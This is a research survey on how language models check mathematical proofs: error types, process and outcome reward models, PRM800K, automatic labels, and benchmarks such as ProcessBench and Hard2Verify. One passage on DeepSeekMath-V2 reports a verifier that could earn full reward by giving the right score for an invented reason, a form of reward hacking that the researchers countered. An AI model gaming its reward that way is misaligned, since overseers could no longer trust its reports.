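In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), seven evaluators with olympiad or research backgrounds read solutions to 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The solutions came from five models of the time, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and no model got more than 4% of its solutions fully right. The evaluators sorted the errors into six types: invented facts, unjustified proposals, generalising from examples, trial and error, circular reasoning and serious miscalculations.

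Invented facts were the most common type of error for four of the models and the second most common for the fifth. Unjustified proposals came next, often with a phrase like "It is easy to show that". Both were more common on problems without a final answer, while guessing and generalising from examples were more common on problems with one. Circular reasoning was more common in geometry than elsewhere. For proofs, checking outside facts and asking for the missing arguments should therefore catch more errors than checking the arithmetic. The models are now old, and the proportions may differ for newer ones.

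*Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a study of model solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, also found that flawed logic was the most common problem. The models, especially o3-mini, often called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) classified flawed solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B in *Right Is Not Enough*. They attributed 59.8% to logical fallacies, 34.1% to guessing, and the remaining 6% or so to circular reasoning, miscalculations and mishandled inequalities. The 59.8% figure is the least informative because "logical fallacies" was their category for anything that didn't fit elsewhere.

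Adding their list of error types to a prompt for grading whole solutions still improved all four models that Guo and colleagues tested. F1, with flawed solutions as the positives, rose from 53% to 67% for QwQ-32B and from 76% to 83% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Sheng and colleagues went further by using a separate judge for each kind of error, a model prompted to look for that error alone. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 olympiad-level inequality problems that ask for a constant or a relation, so a program can also check the final answers. The table shows how often solutions failed each check, averaged over the models tested, and how well the judges did on about 80 human-labelled solutions.

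| Error | Solutions that failed | Judge's catch rate | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising from special cases | 60% | 86% | 97% |
| Logical gap | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| Improper rounding | 27% | 95% | 98% |
| Miscalculation | 7% | 31% | 98% |

The catch rates and pass rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, assuming that sound solutions count as positives. If flawed solutions were the positives instead, the miscalculation judge would have rejected most sound solutions, which doesn't fit with its passing 93% of the test solutions.

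The catch rate for miscalculations is low, even though a program does the arithmetic, because a model first has to copy out the equations and it misses some. In one solution it overlooked 0.4 + 0.0294 + 1.6 = 3.1294, where the correct sum is 2.0294. If the judge performed as badly on the test problems, about 16% of the solutions contained miscalculations, rather than 7%.

A model can also have a low failure rate because its solutions are incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Pro never failed the rounding check, but it gave the right answer to only 7% of the problems, probably because a limit of 10,000 tokens cut many of its solutions short. Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of the problems correctly, yet only 6% of its solutions had the right answer and passed all four error checks.

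A single prompt covering all the error types agreed poorly with the human labels, so asking about each type separately seems worth the extra queries. The comparison somewhat favors the separate judges, because Sheng and colleagues chose each judge's model using results on the same labelled solutions. None of the three lists of error types includes misread problems or symbols that change meaning, so the lists do not show how common those errors are.

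### Objections that a specialist would dismiss

A checker that looks for all these faults will also object to things that don't matter. Suppose a proof begins, "Let n be a positive whole number, and let p be a prime that divides n." The checker may object that n could be 1, which no prime divides. If the proof is meant to show that n and n² have the same prime factors, a specialist would ignore the objection, since neither 1 nor 1² has any. But the proof fails if it is meant to show that every positive whole number has a prime factor, because 1 is a counterexample.

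The prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tells the checker to count a gap as a critical error only if the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not supply the justification by standard methods. If the step is clearly essential and its justification is missing, the checker should lean towards reporting it, because an independent check follows. *Theoria* puts failed audits through a "pedantry filter" before it tries to repair the argument or gives up.

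Some of the objections that such filters remove may be worth keeping. The strict check rejected three sound First Proof submissions, and in two of them the written definition did allow division by zero. Specialists knew what the author meant, but a student or someone reusing the result might not. Such an omission calls for a clearer list of given facts, but it should not count as a mathematical error.

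Asking the checker whether a reader could fill a gap can also fail, because a crucial step that the author calls "trivial" may look easy to the checker too. Having the checker write out the missing argument is safer. If the checker succeeds, the argument can go into the proof as a numbered step, marked as an addition, and a fresh query can check it.

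## Training graders on step labels: PRM800K

A team can train a model to check steps rather than prompting a general one. This process reward model (PRM) learns from solutions in which people have marked the mistakes. An outcome reward model (ORM) needs less labelling because it learns from one label per solution, usually whether the final answer is right.

A PRM normally evaluates each step in context. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines its input as the question, all the earlier steps and the step itself. The input doesn't include a list of premises, so the PRM has to infer what the step depends on.

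### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotations, the researchers had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. The ORM needed no annotators because a program could compare the final answers.

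The table shows how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a correct answer contained a wrong step. The solver, a 70-billion-parameter model, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a vote or a reward model helped pick one.

| Solver's training data | Method of choosing | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
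| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own right-answer solutions | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With a majority vote, the two solvers got almost the same number of answers right, but the one trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer reasoned badly much more often. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. That solver correctly answered 12, but wrote in its solution that "there are 2 days in a day".

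The PRM and the ORM performed about equally well when they chose among solutions by the same solver. The PRM's 3.5% and the ORM's 4.4% are each based on about 200 solutions, and the annotators often disagreed. When both annotators had to find a mistake, the figures were 0.5% for the PRM and 0.6% for the ORM. When only one had to, they were 6.5% and 8.3%.

The ORM may have done so well because it had learned to judge steps anyway. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising sound steps is easier for a model than working out the answer internally and comparing. They warn that this may not hold in other subjects, because in word problems a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

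### How people labelled PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They trained their solver, a version of GPT-4, to put each step on its own line so a program could split its solutions at the line breaks, but the steps did not cite premises.

Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculation in it is easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. The labellers knew the right final answer but had no reference solution, since one might have biased them towards a single approach.

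In one example from the labelling screen, the problem is to find the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The solution uses x for the numerator and gets from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 to 5x = 6x − 14. A next step of "x = 14" would be labelled positive, and "x = −14" would be labelled negative. Repeating that x is the numerator would be labelled neutral, because it is true but gets no closer to the answer.

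In PRM800K, a valid step can be labeled negative if it is unreasonable or includes a calculation that is hard to verify. A process reward model (PRM) trained on these labels may therefore penalize a correct proof for making a large leap. This is useful if the reader wants every detail, but not if the reader only wants to know whether the proof is right.

In a pilot phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers judged several possible continuations at each step and could write their own. They often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. After the pilot, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. This made labelling cheaper and simplified the comparison with outcome labels, because both kinds of label show whether a solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only the location of the first one.

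However, PRM800K has no labels for steps after the first mistake. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that such labels cannot record when a model notices a mistake and corrects it later, as newer models often do. The missing labels are also a problem for premise-cited proofs. In the false proof about 12, step #5 is the first mistake, but the later step "9 divides n²" rests only on #4 and is sound. A labeller who stopped at #5 would never mark that later step, so PRM800K offers little help in teaching a grader which steps remain sound after an error.

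Lightman and colleagues also looked for "convincing wrong-answer solutions" to label, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have mis-scored at least one step in each of these. Many other wrong solutions contain obvious mistakes that the PRM already detects, so training on their labels improves it little. They collected the labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM after each.

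In a separate test with smaller models, the researchers estimated that choosing convincing solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random. Of the chosen solutions, 80% were convincing but had wrong answers, and the other 20% were the most convincing of the remaining solutions. When the researchers retrained the selecting model along the way, training became unstable and the results did not improve.

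The raw collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Lightman and colleagues removed quality-control questions and unfinished work, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They named this dataset PRM800K. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers later mixed in more test questions and removed labellers whose work got worse.

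Most of the solutions in PRM800K are wrong, even though most of the steps are right. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) used the solutions to 150 of the dataset's test problems. Labellers had marked 129 of the 1,152 steps in these solutions as errors, so a checker that accepted every step would be right 89% of the time.

### Picking one solution out of 1,860

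Lightman and colleagues trained GPT-4 as a PRM by having it predict the human label at the end of each step. The trained model can score a whole solution in one pass.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* used 500 competition problems kept out of the training data, with 1,860 solutions to each. The table compares the PRM, whose step scores are multiplied to score each solution, with an ORM and a majority vote. A second test used 234 recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions each.

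| Method of choosing | Right answers, competition problems | Right answers, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| ORM | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The PRM found the right answer to 29 more competition problems than the ORM, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The exam questions were newer than GPT-4's training data, so the PRM's advantage on them is unlikely to come from having seen them before.

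However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large, with 100 random solutions per problem. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, which contains mostly convincing wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues thought an ORM trained only on PRM800K would do badly because so few of its solutions were right. Part of the gap between the two models could therefore come from the choice of solutions. Some of the ORM's training labels were also misleading, because they came from solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

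A smaller experiment removed these differences. Lightman and colleagues used models pretrained with about 200 times less computing power, and trained three kinds of grader on identical solutions. Since human labels would have cost too much, the large PRM supplied most of the labels:

- One grader learned from the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake.
- Another learned only whether the large PRM had accepted every step in the solution.
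- The last learned whether the final answer was right.

The grader trained on step labels picked correct answers most often, regardless of the amount of training data. The grader trained on the large PRM's judgments of whole solutions came second and did clearly better than the grader trained on final answers.

The comparison between the first two is the most relevant to proofs. Their labels came from the same source and differed only in whether they showed where the mistake was, so showing its location helped. Lightman and colleagues explain that a grader with only a whole-solution label has to work out which step was wrong. On hard problems most solutions contain some error, so labeling one more of them wrong adds little information.

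All of these experiments measured how often the grader picked a solution with the right final answer. A grader can do this well and still be a poor proof checker. It can reject most of the sound solutions as long as it ranks one of them first, and it gets full credit for picking a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

The PRM also missed errors in individual solutions. For example, it accepted a step that miscounted the ways for Alice and Bob to exchange balls of the same colour. The step gave five, one for each colour, but Bob had two balls to choose from each time, so the count should have been ten.

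A later experiment showed that a grader can be better than another at picking right answers but worse at finding errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compared a PRM trained on PRM800K with one trained on a larger set of automatic labels. The PRM trained on automatic labels picked the right answer from eight solutions slightly more often (65.9% against 64.9%), but was much worse at finding the first mistake. A majority vote picked more right answers than either PRM, at 66.2%.

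The researchers also found that several publicly available PRMs gave their lowest step score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the final answer, so these models seem to have drifted towards judging the answer instead of the reasoning.

### Automatic labels and the chance of success

Human labels are expensive, so many later PRMs learn from automatic labels, based on how often sampled continuations from a step reach the right final answer. The label can be the fraction of continuations that reach it, or "correct" if at least one does and "incorrect" if none do.

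Continuing from every step takes a lot of computation. OmegaPRM, one of these methods, reduces it with a binary search, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains. It first tests a wrong solution by continuing from its middle step. If some continuations succeed, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. For a solution with 16 steps, four tests are enough to find the first step from which no continuation succeeds. With eight continuations per test, the search uses 32 continuations instead of up to 128.

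But the chance of reaching the right answer from a step doesn't measure whether the step is valid. In GPT-3.5's dice solution, the false claim that the chance of rolling more than 3 is 1/3 led to the right answer because a second mistake cancelled the first. The false step would get the label "correct" if even one continuation made the same second mistake, or noticed the error and corrected it.

Sound steps can get the wrong label too. Suppose a step is valid, but the problem is so hard that each continuation has only a 10% chance of success. With eight independent continuations, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all of them fail and the step is labeled an error. Similarly, a false step would be labeled "correct" 57% of the time if each continuation had a 10% chance of recovering from it.

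*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* found that requiring more than one success out of eight made its PRMs worse. Results improved when a second model judged the steps directly and the training data included only solutions where both methods put the first error in the same place. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on that portion found errors about as well as one trained on all of the second model's labels.

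Theorems have no final answer for a program to compare, so this method can't label proofs without a proof checker to evaluate each continuation, and a proof checker is what the labels are supposed to train.

### Can labels for whole solutions be enough?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from whole-solution labels is not fundamentally much harder than learning from step labels. Their result concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to act to earn a high reward. They assume that a solution has H steps, each with its own true reward, and that the outcome R is the sum of these rewards. Step labels reveal the reward for every step, while whole-solution labels reveal only R.

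The learner can still estimate the step rewards. It considers a set of possible reward functions and chooses the one whose totals best match the known outcomes. Let J(π) be the average true total for solutions by a model π, and let Ĵ(π) be the average under the estimated rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of labelled solutions and M is the number of possible reward functions. C measures how well the labelled solutions cover what π does. It is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often π takes a step from a given state to how often the model that wrote the labelled solutions takes it.

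If many solutions pass through the same state, with different beginnings and endings, their total rewards reveal errors in the estimated rewards for individual steps. In one solution, a reward that is too high can be offset by another that is too low by the same amount. But these errors cannot cancel in every combination of beginning and ending.

Earlier analyses used the ratio of the two models' probabilities of writing an entire solution, which can be enormous. If π is twice as likely as the other model to take each of 20 steps, it is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to write that solution. The new bound avoids such large ratios by comparing single steps.

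The theorem has several assumptions, and they fit proof checking poorly:

- The outcome has to be the sum of the step rewards. The validity of a proof is not naturally a sum, because one invalid step makes the whole proof invalid, just as five would. It is possible to give the whole reward to the last step, but then the rewards don't show where the mistake is.
- The true reward function has to be among those the learner considers.
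- The labelled solutions have to cover the states that π reaches. For a language model the state is usually all the text so far, and two solutions rarely share it for long. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case C is essentially the ratio for entire solutions, which can grow exponentially with length.

The theorem also only guarantees that the estimated average total is accurate. A learner could get the total right and still be wrong about individual steps, so the result does not imply that an ORM can locate errors.

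Even where the theorem applies, step labels may greatly reduce the number of examples needed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a set of solvers that make extra mistakes at one hidden step and slightly fewer elsewhere, so that they all reach the right answer equally often. Step labels reveal which solver is which, but final answers do not. Under the paper's assumptions, step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly n / ln n for solutions with n steps, or about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, who ignore factors that grow only as a power of the number of steps.

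The gap can also be larger when a model has to explore and collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a problem that existing methods solve efficiently with feedback on each step but that is fundamentally harder with feedback only at the end.

In a result relevant to automatic labels, Jia and colleagues also proved that training a solver to maximise the chance of success after each step can produce a worse solver than training it on the true reward. Rewarding the change in that chance leads to the same best solver as the true reward. For example, a step that raises the chance of success from 60% to 90% gets a reward of 0.3 instead of 0.9, and a step that leaves the chance at 90% gets 0. The change is therefore a better reward for training a solver, but it still does not measure whether a step is valid.

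### Trained step graders in 2026

Researchers still train graders on PRM800K, often together with cheaper data. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of it and added three solutions with only an outcome label for each one with step labels. Their PRM estimates two probabilities at each step: α, that the step breaks a valid argument, and β, that it repairs a broken one. If the argument was valid before the step with probability p, the probability afterwards is

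p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × β

With p = 0.9, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, this gives 0.83. The outcome label applies to the last value in this chain, so it also affects what the model learns about earlier steps. This suits a solver that writes out its reasoning and corrects itself along the way, but in a finished proof, a false line stays part of the argument unless the author withdraws it.

PRM800K seems to be of limited use for proofs. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, compared it with labels made by Lean. Claude models wrote proofs that paired each sentence with matching Lean code, without seeing whether the code worked. Lean then found the first step that failed, and another model tried to separate mathematical errors from coding errors. The final set has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 step labels.

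They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on each dataset, with the same method and number of updates. The verdict on the proof made up 30% of the reward and the step labels made up 70%. For a flawed proof, the step score was the share of correct steps the model labelled correct multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labelled incorrect, so a model that labelled every step correct would score zero on that part.

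On olympiad proofs graded by people, the version trained on PRM800K had a balanced accuracy (the average of catch rate and pass rate) of 57%, where guessing would give 50%. It accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only about 30% were fully correct. These figures imply a pass rate of roughly 89% and a catch rate of about 25%. When it had to choose among 16 proofs of the same problem, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, barely more than the 32.4% expected by chance.

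The version trained on Lean labels reached 66% balanced accuracy and picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time. But Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a model on the same proofs with labels from an ordinary model, so the improvement may come from training on proofs rather than from the Lean labels. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps from the two largest groups of mathematical errors without seeing their labels, and judged 26 to be sound.

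General models given only a prompt did much better on the same olympiad proofs. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol had balanced accuracies between 81% and 85%. These models are presumably far larger than Qwen3-4B, so the comparison doesn't show that prompting is better than training. Still, a strong general model is the safer choice for checking proofs unless it costs too much.

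### Training provers on whole-proof scores

A grader can also supply the reward when a model learns to write proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used rewards for whole proofs. Mathematicians scored each training proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. A model called the verifier then learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its predicted score and s was the mathematicians' score.

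Shao and colleagues prompted the verifier to go through the key steps and any that seemed doubtful, but at first they based its reward only on the score and the format of the response. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. To prevent this, they had experts rate some of the analyses and trained a second model to judge whether the faults the verifier reported were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before.

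The prover learned from the verifier, with 76% of its reward for proof quality and 24% for assessing its own work honestly and accurately. With many attempts and repeated checking, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition. Rewards for whole proofs were therefore enough to train a strong prover. Shao and colleagues did not train a version with step rewards, so it is unclear whether those would have worked better.

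In the last two rounds of training, automatic scores replaced the human ones. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and further checks tested whether the faults it reported were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported fault held up, it received a 1. The remaining proofs went to experts or were dropped from the dataset. In spot checks, the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses an error, the flawed proof gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

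## Measuring step checkers: ProcessBench and harder tests

Researchers test a step checker on solutions whose mistakes people have already found, and score it by how often it agrees with those people. The main public tests use different solutions and different rules for which steps count as wrong, so their scores are not comparable.

### How ProcessBench works

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions: 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The problems range from grade school to olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. For each solution, the checker must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right.

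One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts a full turn to get cos 208°. It then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gets cos 28° instead of cos 152°. This error is in the third step, and numbering starts at 0, so the correct response is 2. A checker that answered 3 would get no credit, even though it rightly rejected the solution.

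Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them reference solutions, because even these annotators hesitated over the harder problems. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers left about 30% of the solutions out of ProcessBench, mostly because no three annotators agreed. Among the rest, the first three annotators agreed on 96% of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the flawed solutions to the harder Omni-MATH problems.

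The score is the balanced F1 of two rates: the share of sound solutions that the checker accepts, and the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step. A checker that is right on 95% of sound solutions and 40% of flawed ones scores

2 × 95 × 40 / (95 + 40) ≈ 56%

A checker that accepts every solution scores zero. The overall score is the average of the scores on the four problem sets, so the 400 grade-school solutions count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

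The 40% in this example could mean that the checker accepted the other flawed solutions, or that it rejected them but blamed the wrong step. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for a checker that saw only the earlier steps. It found the first error in 49% of cases, named a wrong step in 38% and missed the error in 13%. When it could also see the later steps, the share with a wrong location fell to 16%. The paper attributes this drop to steps that look like mistakes until a later step uses them. A wrong location matters much more to an author who has to repair the proof than to someone who only wants to know whether to trust it.

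### ProcessBench scores from 2024 to 2026

In the original tests, general models with a suitable prompt did better than the PRMs then available. The PRMs' scores also fell more on hard problems. Skywork-PRM-7B dropped from 71% on GSM8K to 21% on Omni-MATH, while OpenAI's o1-mini dropped from 93% to 82%. Zheng and colleagues trained the best PRM themselves, using the human labels in PRM800K.

| Checker | Kind | Year | ProcessBench score |
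|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM, automatic labels | 2024 | 31.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 2024 | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 2024 | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted model | 2024 | 61.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted model | 2024 | 71.5% |
| o1-mini | Prompted model | 2024 | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 2025 | 78.3% |
| FARE-20B | Trained checker that explains its verdicts | 2025 | about 84% |
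| LCA | PRM, final-answer labels | 2026 | 64.3% |
| RSP | PRM, human and final-answer labels | 2026 | 65.8% |
| GPRM-14B | Trained checker that explains its verdicts | 2026 | 75.8% |

The figure for FARE-20B follows from *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), which reports that the model beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B by 6.1 points and matched GPT-5. LCA comes from *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026). RSP is the model by Gan and colleagues that estimates when an argument breaks and recovers.

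ProcessBench is still useful for comparing small trained checkers. It is much less useful for comparing strong general models, because researchers seldom publish those models' scores. o1-mini's score from 2024 is still the highest in the comparison that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026. GPT-5, which is far better at math, apparently scored a few points lower. Differences of that size may come from the prompt or from wrong labels, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge are more likely on the olympiad problems.

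### Which steps count as wrong

The false proof about 12 shows how much the labelling rule matters. Take the longer version, which adds #7 (by #4), "9 divides n²", and #8 (by #6), "144 divides n²". Step #5, "4 divides n", is the only invalid step. Steps #6 and #8 inherit its error, and #7 does not. There are at least four ways to label the six steps from #3 to #8:

- Only the first error matters. This is the ProcessBench rule, and the correct response is #5.
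- Inherited errors count as wrong. This is the Hard2Verify rule, under which #5, #6 and #8 are wrong.
- Every step after the first error counts as wrong, including #7. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses this rule to turn ProcessBench's labels into a label for every step, and concedes that it may not fit real reasoning.
- Only a planted error counts as wrong. A model could have produced this proof from a sound one by changing "2 divides n" to "4 divides n" and adjusting the lines that follow. If the label goes only on the step where the mistake enters, #5 alone is wrong.

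The table scores three checkers on this proof. The percentages are balanced F1 over the six steps.

| Steps the checker rejects | First error only | Inherited errors wrong | All later steps wrong | Planted error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #5 | Right | 50% | 40% | 100% |
| #5, #6 and #8 | Right | 100% | 86% | 75% |
| #6 | Wrong | 50% | 40% | 0% |

All three checkers reject the proof, so a test of whole-proof verdicts would not distinguish them. Under the Hard2Verify rule, the checker that rejects only #5 identifies the exact mistake but scores 50%, because it misses two of the three wrong steps. The checker that rejects only #6 also scores 50%, even though it accepts the false step and rejects a valid one.

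A checker that is given only a step's premises should reject step 5 and no other. Before scoring such a checker on Hard2Verify, a team should therefore also mark as wrong every step that depends on a rejected step, directly or through other steps. The team should not do this on a test that labels only the original mistake.

Hard2Verify's annotators also had to mark the last step of a proof as wrong if the proof omitted a possible case, since every line of such a proof can be true. When a step claimed that a result followed by a similar argument, they had to confirm that the earlier argument still applied. The "likewise" step in the proof about 12 would have failed that check.

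### Planted errors in PRMBench

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular kinds of error. The test has 6,216 solutions with 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and judged just over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so several percent of the labels may be unreliable. On average, a solution has 13.4 steps and its first error comes at about step 8. Only 2.1 steps per solution are labelled wrong on average, so most steps after the first error count as correct.

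Planting errors lets the researchers control what kind they are. PRMBench has nine categories in three groups:

- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a setting where they do not apply, and false claims made with great confidence.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements, plus a category of sound solutions that reach the answer by different routes.

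Some of this does not fit proof checking. A redundant step counts as an error even if it is true. If the theorem were only that 12 divides n, a checker would lose marks for accepting a true but unnecessary line such as "9 divides n²". The sound solutions also raise the sensitivity scores of lenient models. Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 100% on them but only 47% on missing conditions and 54% on altered statements, so it averaged 67% for the group. The soundness score is the most useful one for proofs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 74% on soundness and 55% on simplicity.

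Overall, people scored 83.8% and the best model in the original tests, a version of Gemini 2, scored 68.8%. GPRM-14B reached 74.6% in 2026, but its training data included solutions with planted errors, which may have given it an advantage on this test. Zhang and colleagues also list a Gemini 2 thinking model at 70.3%, so a difference of a point or two between papers means little.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that checkers do better on planted errors than on natural ones, so a high PRMBench score is weak evidence that a checker will find the mistakes models really make.

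### Hard2Verify: recent olympiad proofs

Hard2Verify is much closer to proof checking. Pandit and colleagues released it in October 2025. They took 80 problems from ten recent contests, almost half of them from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They then had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in steps. Removing badly formatted solutions left 200, with 1,860 steps in total. Annotators judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong.

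Fifty-two annotators did the labelling, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solutions and could use software, including language models. Each solution went through one round of labelling and three of review. This took an average of about two and a half hours per solution, and just over 500 hours in all.

Pandit and colleagues scored checkers on three tasks. In the step task, the checker judges every step in one query. The whole-solution task uses the same answers, and the checker counts as accepting a solution if it accepts every step. In the first-error task, the checker gets a different prompt and gives the number of the first wrong step directly, as in ProcessBench.

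| Checker | Catch rate, steps | Pass rate, steps | Balanced F1, steps | Balanced F1, whole solutions | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 94% | 85.8% | 89.5% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 88% | 83.1% | 85.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 95% | 74.6% | 83.7% | 60.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 98% | 60.4% | 73.4% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22% | 90% | 35.5% | 64.9% | 37.3% |
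| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 98% | 24.7% | 33.6% | 21.3% |

Whole-solution scores are higher than per-step scores because a flawed solution has about five wrong steps on average and the checker only needs to reject one. Claude Sonnet 4 catches 44% of wrong steps, so if its misses were independent, it would reject about 94% of solutions with five wrong steps. It rejected only 59% of the flawed solutions. Misses aren't independent because a checker that accepts a false claim will probably also accept the steps that follow from it.

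A checker can also be right to reject a solution but object to the wrong step. The published rates imply that GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions in the step task. The first step it rejected was the first wrong step in only 107 of these. In the other 41, it either objected to a sound step first or missed the original mistake and caught a later one.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3% on ProcessBench but 37.3% on the same first-error task in Pandit and colleagues' test. They used 100 of the solutions to choose each PRM's cut-off, and the published rates are consistent with a final test on 18 sound and 82 flawed solutions. Accepting one more sound solution would have raised this PRM's pass rate on sound solutions by almost six points, but its balanced F1 by only about one. The 41-point drop is therefore far too large to be explained by the small sample.

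### Why weak checkers miss errors

Weak checkers fail on Hard2Verify mainly because they accept almost everything. In Pandit and colleagues' ranking of general models, the catch rate falls towards zero and the pass rate rises towards 100% as the models get weaker. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58% on ProcessBench. When asked for the first wrong step on Hard2Verify, it accepted 41 of the 42 sound solutions but located the error in only 2 of the 158 flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 2.5%.

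The ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may need a minimum level of that ability. They also read the verdicts of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B and found that it accepted claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it only at a single point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out one case in an argument by cases. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps, but the human annotators objected to them.

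Part of the problem seems to be that checkers tend to approve steps. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines explanations that the small model Qwen3-8B gave when checking solutions in ProcessBench. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The model repeated the wrong result and approved it without redoing the arithmetic. In other cases, it treated a matter of style as a mathematical error.

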